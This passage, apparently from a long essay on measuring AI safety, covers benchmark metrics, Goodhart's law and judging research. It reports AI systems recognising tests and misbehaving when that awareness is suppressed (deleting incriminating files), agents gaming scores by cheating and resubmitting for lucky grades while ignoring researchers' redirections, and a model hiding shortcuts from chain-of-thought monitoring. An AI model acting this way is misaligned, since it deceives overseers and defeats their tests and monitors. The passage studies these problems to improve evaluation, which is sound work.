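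Sometimes a different metric is enough to separate the two. A model is *calibrated* if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. The Brier score, a common measure of this, is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If a(c) is the share of correct answers among those given with confidence c, the Brier score equals

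average of (a(c) − c)² + average of a(c)(1 − a(c)).

Only the first term of the Brier score measures calibration. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.09, while one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0.24. Lower is better, so the first model gets the better score even though both are perfectly calibrated. In tests by Ren and colleagues, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across language models, compared with 0.20 for a measure based on the first term alone.

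#### Does a correlated property still matter?

One reply is that a property can be worth improving even if it rises with capability. Ren and colleagues mention a version of this argument, in which a model's abilities might carry over to new situations better than its good aims do. A correlation with capability also can't show whether a property will improve enough, or soon enough. If truthfulness rises with capability but is still poor when models become dangerous, someone needs to work on it.

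The correlations also compare different models, while a safety researcher usually changes one model and tests it before and after. If the model's TruthfulQA score rises but its general knowledge doesn't, greater capability is unlikely to be the reason. Ren and colleagues answer that people tend to stop controlling for capability once a benchmark becomes popular. That is a good reason to measure capability alongside safety every time, but not to reject the benchmark. They also call alignment theory a counterproductive guide to research, but these correlations can't support such a broad claim.

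Later results partly confirm the finding. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability tests than to one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the relationship was negative, so more capable models did worse and nobody could present their capability as safety. Refusal was an exception to the general pattern.

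These correlations can also change as developers work on a problem. In 2024, more capable models were more sycophantic. But Claude Fable 5, one of the most capable models of August 2026, had a Pander Score near 0 in conversation. These results come from different tests, so the comparison is loose, but a correlation measured on one generation of models may not hold for the next.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

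Evaluation awareness can also stop a test from predicting behaviour. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic gave it 100 invented scenarios in which it could do something unethical, such as deleting evidence of payments it had received. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), it acted unethically in none of them, compared with about 11% for its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. But more than 80% of the time, it also remarked that it was being tested.

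The UK AI Security Institute, an outside tester, also found that an early version of the new model mentioned that it might be in a test in 16.6% of the institute's scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. But when the institute asked the models directly to distinguish tests from real use, the new model did about as well as earlier ones. It may have been more inclined to mention its suspicions without being much better at detecting tests.

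Anthropic's steering experiment used 14 vectors that seemed to represent the recognition of tests. Ten were sparse autoencoder latents with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of short prompts. One pair contrasted an AI undergoing a test with an AI talking to a user. The researchers steered the model away from each vector separately, and it mentioned tests less often every time. With the most effective vectors, the model misbehaved in 8–9% of the scenarios. With most of the others, the rate was between 1% and 5% or stayed at 0%.

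In one scenario, the model worked for a company that had been sharing its trade techniques with students, and a compliance scan was about to expose this. The model could delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Normally it refused and did not mention a test. With one of the vectors suppressed, it completed its routine tasks and then deleted the files. This suggests the model may have recognised tests even when it did not say so.

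#### Why 8% is not the true rate either

The 8% figure is close to the highest result from 14 vectors, and the researchers had tuned the steering strength to get the largest effect that didn't garble the model's answers. It also comes from only 100 scenarios, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 4% to 15%. Even when the measured rate is 0%, the underlying rate could be up to 3% or 4%.

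Steering might also have caused some of the misbehaviour. Anthropic steered the model away from ten random latents and saw no misaligned actions, so it is unlikely that just any disturbance would cause them. But suppressing the idea of a test could still have damaged the model's reasoning, or pushed it into taking every action available without thinking about the ethics. In the file-deletion example, the model did not reason aloud about deleting the files, though it usually does reason aloud when it misbehaves without steering. The steering vector might also combine the idea of a test with the idea of behaving well, so that suppressing one weakens the other.

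These problems could make the 8% figure too high, but it could also be too low, because the steering only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested. Even the right figure for these scenarios would not apply to ordinary conversations, in which a model rarely has the chance to destroy evidence against itself.

Other tests suggest much of the improvement was real. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the model mentioned being tested every time and never misbehaved. With its awareness suppressed, it misbehaved in at most a few of the 50, while Sonnet 4 had misbehaved in over 40%. In a set about financial crimes, it mentioned being tested only 10% of the time, and it never misbehaved with any vector. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that the model also improved in situations it could not have distinguished from real use.

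The claim by Google DeepMind's interpretability team that the tests had been measuring evaluation awareness and not alignment seems too strong. The team also describes the model as deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass. Anthropic thinks a simpler explanation is possible, since noticing a test could just remind a model of its principles.

A developer can also decline to publish a score it doesn't trust. For its next small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic withheld the full results of a set of tests about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime, because the model so often recognised them as tests. The programmer Simon Willison reproduces the passage on his blog. A longer-term answer is to try out methods on models whose behaviour outside tests is already known. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training model organisms to act differently when someone evaluates them.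 Researchers can use these models to check whether suppressing a model's awareness of being tested makes it behave as it does outside tests or produces some third kind of behaviour.

### Checking HarmBench

A researcher might use HarmBench, one of the jailbreak benchmarks in the study by Chen and colleagues, to measure a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of 81 models on 398 HarmBench prompts, using data from HELM Safety, a leaderboard run by Stanford researchers.

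The prompts cover topics from cybercrime and chemical weapons to harassment. Half are direct requests, a quarter put the request in a longer context, and a quarter ask for copyrighted text. The copyright prompts fit the definition badly because whether a model reproduces a song depends mostly on whether it memorised the words.

Stewart and colleagues tested this with *item response theory*, a method from educational testing. In a common version, the probability that model i passes prompt j is

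σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)),

where θᵢ is the model's tendency to refuse, bⱼ is the difficulty of the prompt, aⱼ is how sharply the prompt separates models, and σ converts the result into a probability. If HarmBench measured one tendency, a single θ for each model would be enough. But the researchers predicted results they had held back better when they gave each model three, one for each type of prompt. The typical probability they assigned to what actually happened rose from about 72% to 77%. Without the copyright prompts, separating the other two types raised it by only about 1 point. The researcher should therefore leave out the copyright prompts or score them separately.

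**Agreement.** HELM Safety includes three other sets of harmful requests, but the models pass them 92–94% of the time on average, so these sets hardly distinguish one model from another. Refusal benchmarks often disagree, so the researcher needs to run a harder one to find out whether it ranks the models the same way HarmBench does.

HarmBench scores don't simply reflect a model's capability. Ren and colleagues tested the benchmark with three kinds of jailbreak and found correlations with capability of between −0.28 and −0.43. But a model that refused everything would get a perfect score, so researchers also need a test of excessive refusal. Desai and colleagues found that models that do well on refusal tests tend to do badly on tests of excessive refusal.

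Comparisons between companies also need care. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic with the same estimated tendency to refuse still differed on 13 prompts. When Stewart and colleagues scored the three types separately, the number fell to one. The comparison involved only 32 models, and it can't rule out real differences between the companies on particular subjects.

Yu and colleagues use HarmBench to predict what copyright failures might cost a company. GPT-4 Turbo failed on 0.6% of the relevant prompts. They combine this rate with estimates of how often users try such requests, how often anyone sues and typical damages, and get roughly $10,000 a year for a service with 3.6 million queries. But this calculation assumes that the model fails as often in real use as it does on the benchmark, so it can't show that the two rates are similar.

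To check whether HarmBench scores track how models behave in real use, a researcher could use the scores to predict which of several models will comply with harmful requests most often, write the prediction down, and then count the replies that comply in a sample of real conversations with each model. She would need a company's logs or a large public collection of conversations. Without that evidence, she can reasonably use HarmBench to test whether a change makes one model refuse more harmful requests, but not to decide which of two companies sells the safer model.

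## What happens when people or AI agents optimise the score

A benchmark can pass these checks and still become a poor guide once somebody tries to raise its score, because people mostly check benchmarks by comparing models that companies built for other purposes. A researcher who tries 100 training methods and keeps the highest-scoring one selects for the property she wants, but also for anything else that raises the score.

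The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it to control something. The better-known short form of *Goodhart's law* is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms that the short form does not separate, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

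### Four ways a score and a goal come apart

In *regressional* Goodhart, the score is an imperfect guide to the goal, so the top scorer probably had some luck or an irrelevant advantage. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. In safety research, a developer might train 20 versions of a model and release the one that deceived its testers least often. That version is probably better than average but not as good as its score suggests, since another version might have come first on different questions.

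*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the score beyond the range in which it was related to the goal. Ordinary models that express uncertainty more often may well be more honest. But if a developer keeps rewarding expressions of uncertainty, the resulting model may express uncertainty even about whether Paris is in France. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because none of the original models behaved this way.

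In *causal* Goodhart, the score and the goal are correlated, but raising the score does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the example of answer length. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers take more words. A reward model can then learn to give longer answers higher scores, and a language model trained to maximise that score will write longer answers that are no more informative.

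In *adversarial* Goodhart, a person or AI agent manipulates the measure for their own reasons. For example, a model may behave well only because it has recognised a test. In 2022 this was mostly a worry about the future, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warns that its findings may break down once models are capable of such manipulation. In 2026, some AI agents doing safety research repeatedly manipulated their own scores.

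How much harm optimising a score does depends partly on how large the score's errors can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) treats the difference between the measure and the goal as random and proves that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur (the tail of the distribution). It distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the score further is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. If errors follow a normal distribution, a method with a higher score is still better on average, but if a few errors are enormous, the highest scores may come almost entirely from those errors.

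If a hidden shortcut gives a method nearly all the right answers, the method's score will be far too high. Suppose one method in 200 contains such a shortcut and nobody notices. A search through 150 methods has a 53% chance of including at least one, and a method with the shortcut will probably score highest.

### The best of 150 equal methods

Ordinary noise can also produce an impressive winner. Suppose a researcher tests 150 methods that would each close 30% of the gap, and that each measured score has a standard error of 0.03. The highest of 150 draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.65 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the winner will appear to close

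0.30 + 2.65 × 0.03 ≈ 0.38.

The extra 0.08 is entirely luck. It depends much more on the standard error than on the number of methods, as these average overestimates show:

| Equally good methods tested | Standard error 0.03 | Standard error 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.046 | 0.015 |
| 150 | 0.080 | 0.027 |
| 1,000 | 0.097 | 0.032 |

Real methods differ in quality, which makes the problem smaller. Let m be the average score of all the methods, s the standard deviation of their true quality and σ the standard error of each score. If quality and error both follow normal distributions, the best estimate for a method that scored x is

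m + (x − m) · s²/(s² + σ²).

With s = 0.06 and σ = 0.03, the fraction is 0.8. The winner of 150 would typically score about 0.48, and the formula lowers that to 0.44. This correction applies Bayes' theorem, which is why *Embedded Agency* describes regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest kind to beat.

An inflated record can also hide real progress. Suppose the best of 150 equally good methods holds the record with a score of 38% of the gap closed, and a new method's true performance is 35%. The new method is better than all 150, but it has only about a 16% chance of beating the record in a single test, so a researcher who keeps only methods that top the leaderboard would probably discard it.

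### Nine agents and a weak teacher

The best-known example of AI agents optimising a safety score is the weak-to-strong study of April 2026. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether agents could do alignment research on their own, so they needed a problem whose results could be graded. They chose weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker teacher, because it resembles a future system learning from people less intelligent than itself.

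Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, acknowledges that the researchers deliberately picked a problem unusually well suited to automation. They also picked it because, if agents found a method that worked across many subjects, developers might later use that method to train other agents to judge fuzzy research, for which reliable labels are scarce.

The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak teacher's accuracy and the accuracy the strong student reaches when it learns from correct labels.

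The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with about half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with about 4 billion. Wen and colleagues wanted a teacher that did better than chance and a large gap between the two models, so that there was something to recover. They also wanted both models small enough for a training run to take less than two hours.

They built three datasets, each with a choice between two labels. The models judged which of two chat replies was better, whether an answer to a maths problem was correct, or whether a piece of code was correct. Each dataset had one test from the same source as the training data and another from a different or harder source. For example, the second maths test used problems from the AIME, an American competition.

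The researchers tried to make the datasets hard to cheat on. In the coding data, they balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty, so that a model couldn't guess the label from how hard the problem was. The agents still found ways to do the maths and coding tasks without learning from the teacher. The team therefore used chat preferences for the main search and kept the maths and coding datasets for checking the results.

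#### From 0.23 to 0.97

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. Their best result was 0.23.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each worked in its own isolated environment, but they shared findings on a forum and could download one another's code. They had no access to the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a remote server for scoring as often as they liked. After five more days, 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000, their best method scored 0.97.

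The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or changing how much weight each training example received. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on the same few ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. A fixed workflow also made the agents perform worse, because it stopped them from trying a small experiment before committing to a large one.

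The comparison with people is uneven because the two researchers were tuning existing methods and could have worked at most 336 hours between them, even without sleeping. The 0.97 is probably too high, since Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions effectively turned their test into development data. In the extreme case, an agent trained a model many times with different random seeds, kept the one that happened to score highest and used it to train the next generation.

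#### Other subjects and a production model

The maths and coding datasets provide better evidence because the agents had not developed these methods on them. The researchers adjusted the settings of the top-scoring method for each dataset but changed nothing else. The method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. A second method scored 0.75 on maths but reduced performance on coding. It relied heavily on the strong model's judgements from before training, which were much less accurate for code than for maths.

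Anthropic's researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system, where it gained half a point, well within the noise. Wen and colleagues identify it as a method that had scored 0.78, so nobody seems to have run this test on the method that scored 0.97. However, The Decoder, in *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, reported that the winning method's effect had vanished, and Anthropic also calls the tested method the agents' most effective.

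This method's design suggests why it failed. It uses the teacher's confidence and the strong model's own preferences to estimate how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong. It then corrects the labels, trains the student on them and repeats the estimate with the student's predictions. On the production data, the strong model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers had only asked it to choose immediately between A and B. They suspect that letting it reason first would have produced clearer preferences, but they haven't tested this. A single failed attempt with this method is weak evidence that the others would fail too, but the study contains no evidence that any of them improves a production model.

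#### Cheating that nobody predicted

Some agents cheated by finding patterns in the data that revealed the answers, which made the teacher unnecessary. Others got answers through the scoring system or by using tools in ways that bypassed both models. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries.

The researchers had not predicted any of these hacks, despite putting substantial effort into preventing cheating. When they patched the environment, the agents found new ways around it. So although a careful team should list every cheat it can think of beforehand, it will probably still miss some.

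### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

In August 2026 Arcadia Impact published an account of what agents do between submissions. In each run, four to six Claude agents typically worked for about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions, with their scores shown on a shared leaderboard. The researchers also ran *check-ins*, in which they copied an agent's conversation partway through a run and asked the copy what its goal was and whether it would act differently without the competition. A judge model then rated from 0 to 100 how well the agent's aims matched what the researchers wanted.

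In the first run, the agents taught a model invented concepts. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge, who knew the task well, reported that everybody had done valuable work, but the check-ins contradicted this. One agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor. Another had decided that the public score was uninformative and begun optimising against the held-out one. A third had concluded that the differences between the leading methods were mostly noise, and submitted more than ten near-identical versions, hoping that one would score well by chance.

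When asked, the third agent said that the final ranking counted only its best score and that it would have stopped much earlier without a competition. It understood selection on noise, but the rules rewarded the inflated scores that such selection produces. The best of ten equally good entries, for example, will score about 1.5 standard errors too high.

The second run went much better. The agents had to give a model a property that would survive later training without damaging the model's general abilities. Their first methods already scored about as well as the metric allowed, so they had nothing to gain by raising the score further. They invented harder tests, improved their methods against them and eventually solved the problem. A repeat of the run with one fewer agent went much the same way.

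Arcadia Impact calls this by far its most successful run and suggests that the agents pursued the spirit of the task because they could no longer pursue the letter. That may be right, but the agents may also have done well because they could see what a better measure would look like. One fairly obvious way to make this task harder is to put the model through tougher training afterwards. Two runs of one task aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

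The third task had no such obvious measure. The agents had to collect evidence and write a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions were spreading to AI safety researchers who used it. Judge models graded the post. After about 150 submissions, its content had barely changed. The agents had noticed that one judge gave the same text 5.75 one time and 3.0 another, so they kept resubmitting it, hoping for a higher score. If a judge's scores for one text vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 20 identical submissions will score nearly 2 points above the text's average.

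The researchers intervened three times, by asking the agents to try something new, changing the weights in the score, and supplying a human-written draft. Each time, the agents went back to resubmitting. They put their original instructions to maximise the score ahead of later requests to do good research. The same thing happened in a second run with a different Claude model and no interventions. The researchers admit that fixing the post's conclusion in advance may have suggested to the agents that honesty was not the priority.

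Even this run contained some real work. After a restart, one agent stopped resubmitting its rivals' entries and began collecting data from the Alignment Forum, where many safety researchers publish. When it lost first place on the leaderboard, it went back to optimising the score. The researcher had dismissed the whole run and missed the data collection.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

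Optimisation can also damage a measure that nobody intended to optimise. Developers often read a model's chain of thought to check whether it is taking shortcuts, which only works while the model writes down what it is doing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning.

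The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. During training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who counted only the words would have mistakenly reported success.

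If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there would be 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model would have taken about 11 of the first 100 silently and about 46 of the later 126. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while those it discussed would have fallen by only about a tenth.

This is a nearly pure case of causal Goodhart. The model's plan to take a shortcut had caused both the shortcut and the words about it, and the penalty mostly removed the words. Baker and colleagues deliberately penalised bad intentions in a model's reasoning and got much the same result. For comparison, in a similar Google run where the reasoning was hidden from whatever assigned the penalty, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning.

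Google's policy is to avoid training against its monitors or using the monitors' findings as a training signal. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the policy in *Gemini 4 Argon*, thinks developers who follow such rules have so far avoided serious damage to this kind of monitoring, but that it is getting harder for other reasons. One reason may be indirect pressure, where training on a model's answers also changes how it writes its reasoning.

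### Safeguards and what they miss

These cases suggest five safeguards. Each deals with some of the four mechanisms and is nearly useless against others.

#### Fresh datasets

The most widely useful safeguard is to test the winning method on data that nobody used to develop it. If the method scored well because the original questions happened to suit it, or because an agent extracted answers from the scoring system, that advantage won't carry over to new questions. Wen and colleagues recommend entirely new datasets for this reason.

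But a new dataset may contain the same flaw as the old one. In the weak-to-strong study, methods that exploited patterns in the maths and coding data also did well on the second tests, which the researchers had designed to be different. Harder questions from a similar source can still contain similar patterns that reveal the answers, so testing on a new subject is safer.

A dataset also stops being fresh once its results influence what the researcher does next. If she tries the top ten methods on it and reports the best result, she has selected on noise again. With a standard error of 0.03, that could inflate the reported score by nearly 0.05. She should choose one method before using the dataset, or keep another dataset for the final score.

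#### Repeated scoring

Averaging nine independent scores for each method cuts a standard error of 0.03 to 0.01. With 150 equally good methods, it also reduces how much luck inflates the best score, from 0.08 to about 0.03. Doing this for every method usually takes too many resources, but a researcher can do it for the leading few. Arcadia Impact could have removed most of the agents' reason to resubmit the same text by ranking each text on its average score instead of its best. The agents might then have changed a word or two and submitted the text as new, so near-duplicates would need to share an average.

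Repeating a measurement only reduces noise from sources that vary between repeats. Asking a judge model to grade the same answers nine times averages out its inconsistency, but the choice of questions may still favour one method. Training the model again with a new random seed helps account for chance differences between training runs, but takes much more compute. Neither kind of repetition removes a consistent error. If a judge model gives long answers higher scores, the average of nine scores will have the same bias.

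#### Limits on submissions

For agents that submit hundreds of entries, Wen and colleagues found that a limit on submissions suppressed cheating only when it was extremely strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and cheated in the same ways.

Limiting submissions is also a weak defence against scores that are high by chance. Cutting the number of equally good methods from 150 to 10 reduces the winner's expected overestimate only from 0.08 to 0.046, a smaller improvement than scoring each method nine times. A limit also deprives researchers of the quick feedback that makes a score useful. And it cannot stop an agent from exploiting a pattern it found in the training data, because that takes only one submission.

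#### Reading the methods

A person who reads how a method works can notice that it never uses the teacher's labels, even if it scores well. Anthropic concludes that people need to inspect both the results and the methods of automated researchers. This is practical for now. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' ideas than they would have coming up with them.

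Arcadia Impact's agents produced more than anyone could read closely, and their descriptions drifted into private jargon as a run went on. Readers also tend to find what they expect. The researcher who thought the first run had gone well missed the cheating in it, and another, who thought the third run had failed, missed its good work. Having another AI read the logs may not help if the researcher asks it to look for evidence of what she already believes.

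Check-ins caught some of what these readers missed, but an agent can lie when asked about its goals. The agent that openly described its lottery had apparently not learned to hide it, and Google's accident suggests one way a model could learn to. Training agents to give better answers at check-ins would risk losing an honest source of information. Wen and colleagues suggest training agents to make their work legible, which may be safer if the reward depends only on clarity, but someone would still have to check that clear explanations were true.

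#### Replacing the target

When the measure itself is at fault, the remedy is a new measure. A researcher who discovers that the winning model refuses everything might add a test of excessive refusal. If everyone gets the top score on a test, the researcher might build a harder one, as the agents in Arcadia Impact's second run did. Changing the measure is the main defence against extremal Goodhart, because people often learn which extremes are a problem only by reaching them.

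A new target has faults that nobody has found yet. The agents in the third run adapted to the new weights within hours, and Wen and colleagues' patches led only to new hacks. Replacing a target also makes earlier results hard to compare, unless the researcher rescores the old methods on the new measure. She may also be tempted to blame the measure whenever her favourite method does badly. It helps to write down the old target's faults before seeing how the methods rank on the new one.

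Sometimes a researcher can see that the top-scoring answer is bad but can't describe the fault in a way that a program could score. In that case, changing the weights again is unlikely to help. Arcadia Impact's third run, for example, would probably have gone better if a person had judged the blog posts.

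## Judging results that no score can settle

Replacing a bad score with a person's judgement helps only if that judgement is more accurate than the score. Safety researchers rely on judgement to choose between proposals, to infer what a result on today's models implies about future ones, and to decide whether a model is safe. The best data so far are on choosing between proposals.

### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

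*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how far AI safety researchers agree about which research is worth doing. The team started from 93 proposals that people had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals, and the team added some questions of its own. The model then wrote three new proposals for each of 45 questions. One of these 135 proposals would test whether an AI that has worked inside a monitoring system learns enough from details such as response times to attack that system more successfully.

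Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience judged the proposals. Four of them read each set of three proposals, scored each one from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher), and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements before revising its scores. The two pairs did not discuss the proposals with each other, so Baig and colleagues could check one pair's scores against the other's.

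The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the other pair. Choosing at random would match 50% of the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All preferences | 53% | 49% |

The paper's headline result, a rise in agreement from 53% to 68%, combines two changes. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, and keeping only the strong preferences raised it to 59%. Researchers had to do both to get clearly above chance, and fewer than a fifth of the preferences were strong enough to keep.

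The 68% comes from about 60 comparisons, so its standard error is around 6 points, and one researcher supplied roughly half of the comparisons. The rise from 59% could therefore be luck. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave only 57%, which is some evidence that talking added information, but the 57% comes from 44 comparisons.

To build a benchmark, the team kept pairs of proposals that one researcher, after discussion, had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. It also compared proposals written for different questions, which produced many more pairs. Four proposals appeared too often, one of them in 40 of the 166 pairs, so the team limited each proposal to ten appearances. That left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

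Researchers from the other discussion pair agreed with 77% of these labels, and the paper treats that rate as the accuracy of a human expert. The figure depends somewhat on which pairs are counted. Dropping a different set of surplus pairs could have given between 70% and 82%. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, and without the four most common proposals it was about 70%.

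The 77% also comes from unusually easy choices, where somebody felt sure that one proposal was much better. A funder choosing between two fairly good proposals faces a situation closer to the 53%. If two reviewers differ by a point and neither feels strongly, there is little reason to expect a third reviewer to side with either, so the funder might as well pick the cheaper project or run a quick pilot of both.

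### From agreement to correctness

Nobody carried out the 135 proposals, so nobody knows which were worth doing. Agreement does limit how accurate the researchers can be. Whenever two people disagree about which of two proposals is better, exactly one of them is right (ignoring ties). If they agree 77% of the time, their average accuracy is therefore at most

1 − 0.23/2 = 88.5%.

At 77% agreement, raters' average accuracy could in principle be as low as 11.5%, because they could be wrong every time they agree. At 53% agreement, it can't exceed 76.5%. If errors were independent, 77% agreement would imply an accuracy of about 87%, but people who read the same papers and attend the same fellowships probably make some of the same mistakes.

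Baig and colleagues asked five AI models which proposal in each pair was more important, more feasible and more novel. The researchers' preferences correlated at 0.36 to 0.51 with the models' ratings of novelty, but only at 0.07 to 0.23 with the ratings of importance. This hints that the researchers share a preference for new ideas. The models may be poor judges of importance. The researchers may also value novelty more than they should, in which case they would agree with one another and still choose badly.

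Finding out would mean carrying out all 50 proposals in the benchmark. A project in the fellowship takes two people four months, so this would take about 33 years of one person's work, and somebody would still have to decide which results mattered. *TastyBench*, an earlier project by Mahajan and colleagues (2025), uses an outcome that is easier to observe. It fits a line to each paper's citation count over time and ranks papers by the slope. This tests predictions against a later outcome, but the researchers who cite a paper may share the same tastes.

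### The scores of 19 models

The best of the 19 AI models tested, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and the worst matched 41%. The newest model tested came out in late July 2026, and no scores for later models seem to be public.

These results are barely distinguishable from guessing. On 92 pairs, a model that guessed at random would have a standard error of 5.2 points, and the best of 19 such models would score about 60% on average. The 19 real models averaged 52%, and their scores varied about as much as random guessing would produce. The small and fairly old Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 56%, ahead of the much more capable Claude Opus 5 at 51%. Fable 5 may have some real ability, since its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and rose by as much when it had to score proposals one at a time. But both tests used the same pairs, so the two gains are not fully independent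 evidence.

Some of the models' failures had little to do with judging research. The instructions told everyone to ignore how well a proposal answered its question. Fable 5 chose correctly on 69% of pairs written for different questions, but on only 31% of the 18 pairs written for the same question. In many of their explanations, the models favoured whichever proposal answered the question better, which may explain the lower score. When the team hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 points on these 18 pairs.

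The comparison with people is also uneven. Readers of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that only the researchers could discuss their judgements, and that each researcher spent only about ten minutes on a proposal. One of the project's researchers agreed that it would be fairer to compare the models with pairs of researchers after discussion. Before discussion, the researchers hardly agreed with one another either.

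Models do better at judging arguments. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) tested them partly on 1,461 arguments about philosophy, decision theory and the risks of AI. These questions have no answer key, so the models had to reproduce experts' ratings of how good each argument was. On the whole index, which also includes tests of logical consistency and decision theory, Claude Opus 5 came first with 73.6, where 0 is random guessing and the practical maximum is about 91. The same model was near chance on research proposals. However, one researcher rated nearly all the arguments, so a high score partly means agreeing with her.

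### Errors that reviewers tend to miss

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute think systematic error is a more fundamental problem than disagreement. They call a task *hard to supervise* if people's judgements of the results are systematically wrong. Using more reviewers tends to cancel out careless mistakes but not systematic ones, because every reviewer makes the same systematic mistakes.

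This matters most when developers train AI agents on human approval. Suppose an agent's papers contain ten obvious errors and ten subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They catch ten errors and miss ten. If training removes each kind of error at the rate reviewers catch it, one obvious error and nine subtle ones remain. Reviewers will then catch about two errors instead of ten, a drop of 82%, so the papers will look far more reliable. But reviewers will still miss about eight errors, only 18% fewer than before.

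Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons to expect AI research to be harder to check than human research. Agents may make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the experiment's purpose to the model being tested. Agents also produce more papers than people can read carefully, and their arguments may eventually use concepts that people can't follow. If agents begin to design the metrics as well, a flaw in a metric will affect every study that optimizes for that metric.

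Much of this is a forecast. The paper's evidence from current models includes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and another where GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Those cases were detected, so they can't show that errors escape reviewers. According to the paper, many such errors are fairly easy to catch at present. The argument that training on approval favours hidden errors still seems strong, because it only requires that reviewers notice some kinds of error more often than others. We don't yet know how large the effect will be.

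### Five studies and one assumption

An overall verdict can be wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving some evidence that the next AI agent isn't scheming. If all ten assume the same false theory of how agents behave, they provide much less reassurance than they seem to.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose five studies have each cleared a model, and each would wrongly clear a scheming model 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five will clear a schemer with probability

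0.1⁵ = 0.00001,

or once in 100,000. But suppose all five assume that the model can't tell when someone is testing it. If there is a 5% chance that this is false, and a schemer that recognises tests would pass all five, then the studies fail together at least 5% of the time. That is 5,000 times as often. Each study can still have an error rate of 10% when taken alone, so checking the studies one by one wouldn't reveal the problem.

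| Evidence that the model is not scheming | Chance that all of it is wrong about a schemer |
|---|---|
| One study | 10% |
| Five independent studies | 0.001% |
| Five studies that share the assumption | 5% |
| Ten studies that share the assumption | 5% |
| Five that share it and one that does not | 0.5% |

Once a few studies share an assumption, further studies that share it add almost nothing, while a single study that avoids it cuts the risk by a factor of ten. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is scheming, and that a harmless model would always pass. If the model passes five independent studies, that chance falls to about 1 in 400,000, but it falls only to about 1 in 80 if the studies share the assumption. A company might reasonably release a model in the first case and refuse to in the second.

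In practice, it is hard to find what the studies share. It is easy to see that two papers use the same interpretability tool, but harder to notice that the agents who wrote them have the same weights and training data, or that the human reviewers share a bias. Which studies would fail together can also change suddenly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to manipulate its own training, which would cause every study that had assumed this was impossible to fail at once.

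Relying on a few key papers simplifies the pattern, but somebody has to pick them. If an AI agent picks them, the verdict depends on its judgement of which papers are important, which is hard to check.

### Carlsmith's answer

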